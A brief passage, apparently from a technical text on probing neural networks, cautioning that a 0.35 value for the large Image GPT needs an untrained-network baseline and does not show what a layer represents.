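For example, the value of 0.35 for the large Image GPT still needs to be compared with the value for an untrained version of the network. It also gives no evidence about whether the layer represents the number of objects, their location or any text in the picture.
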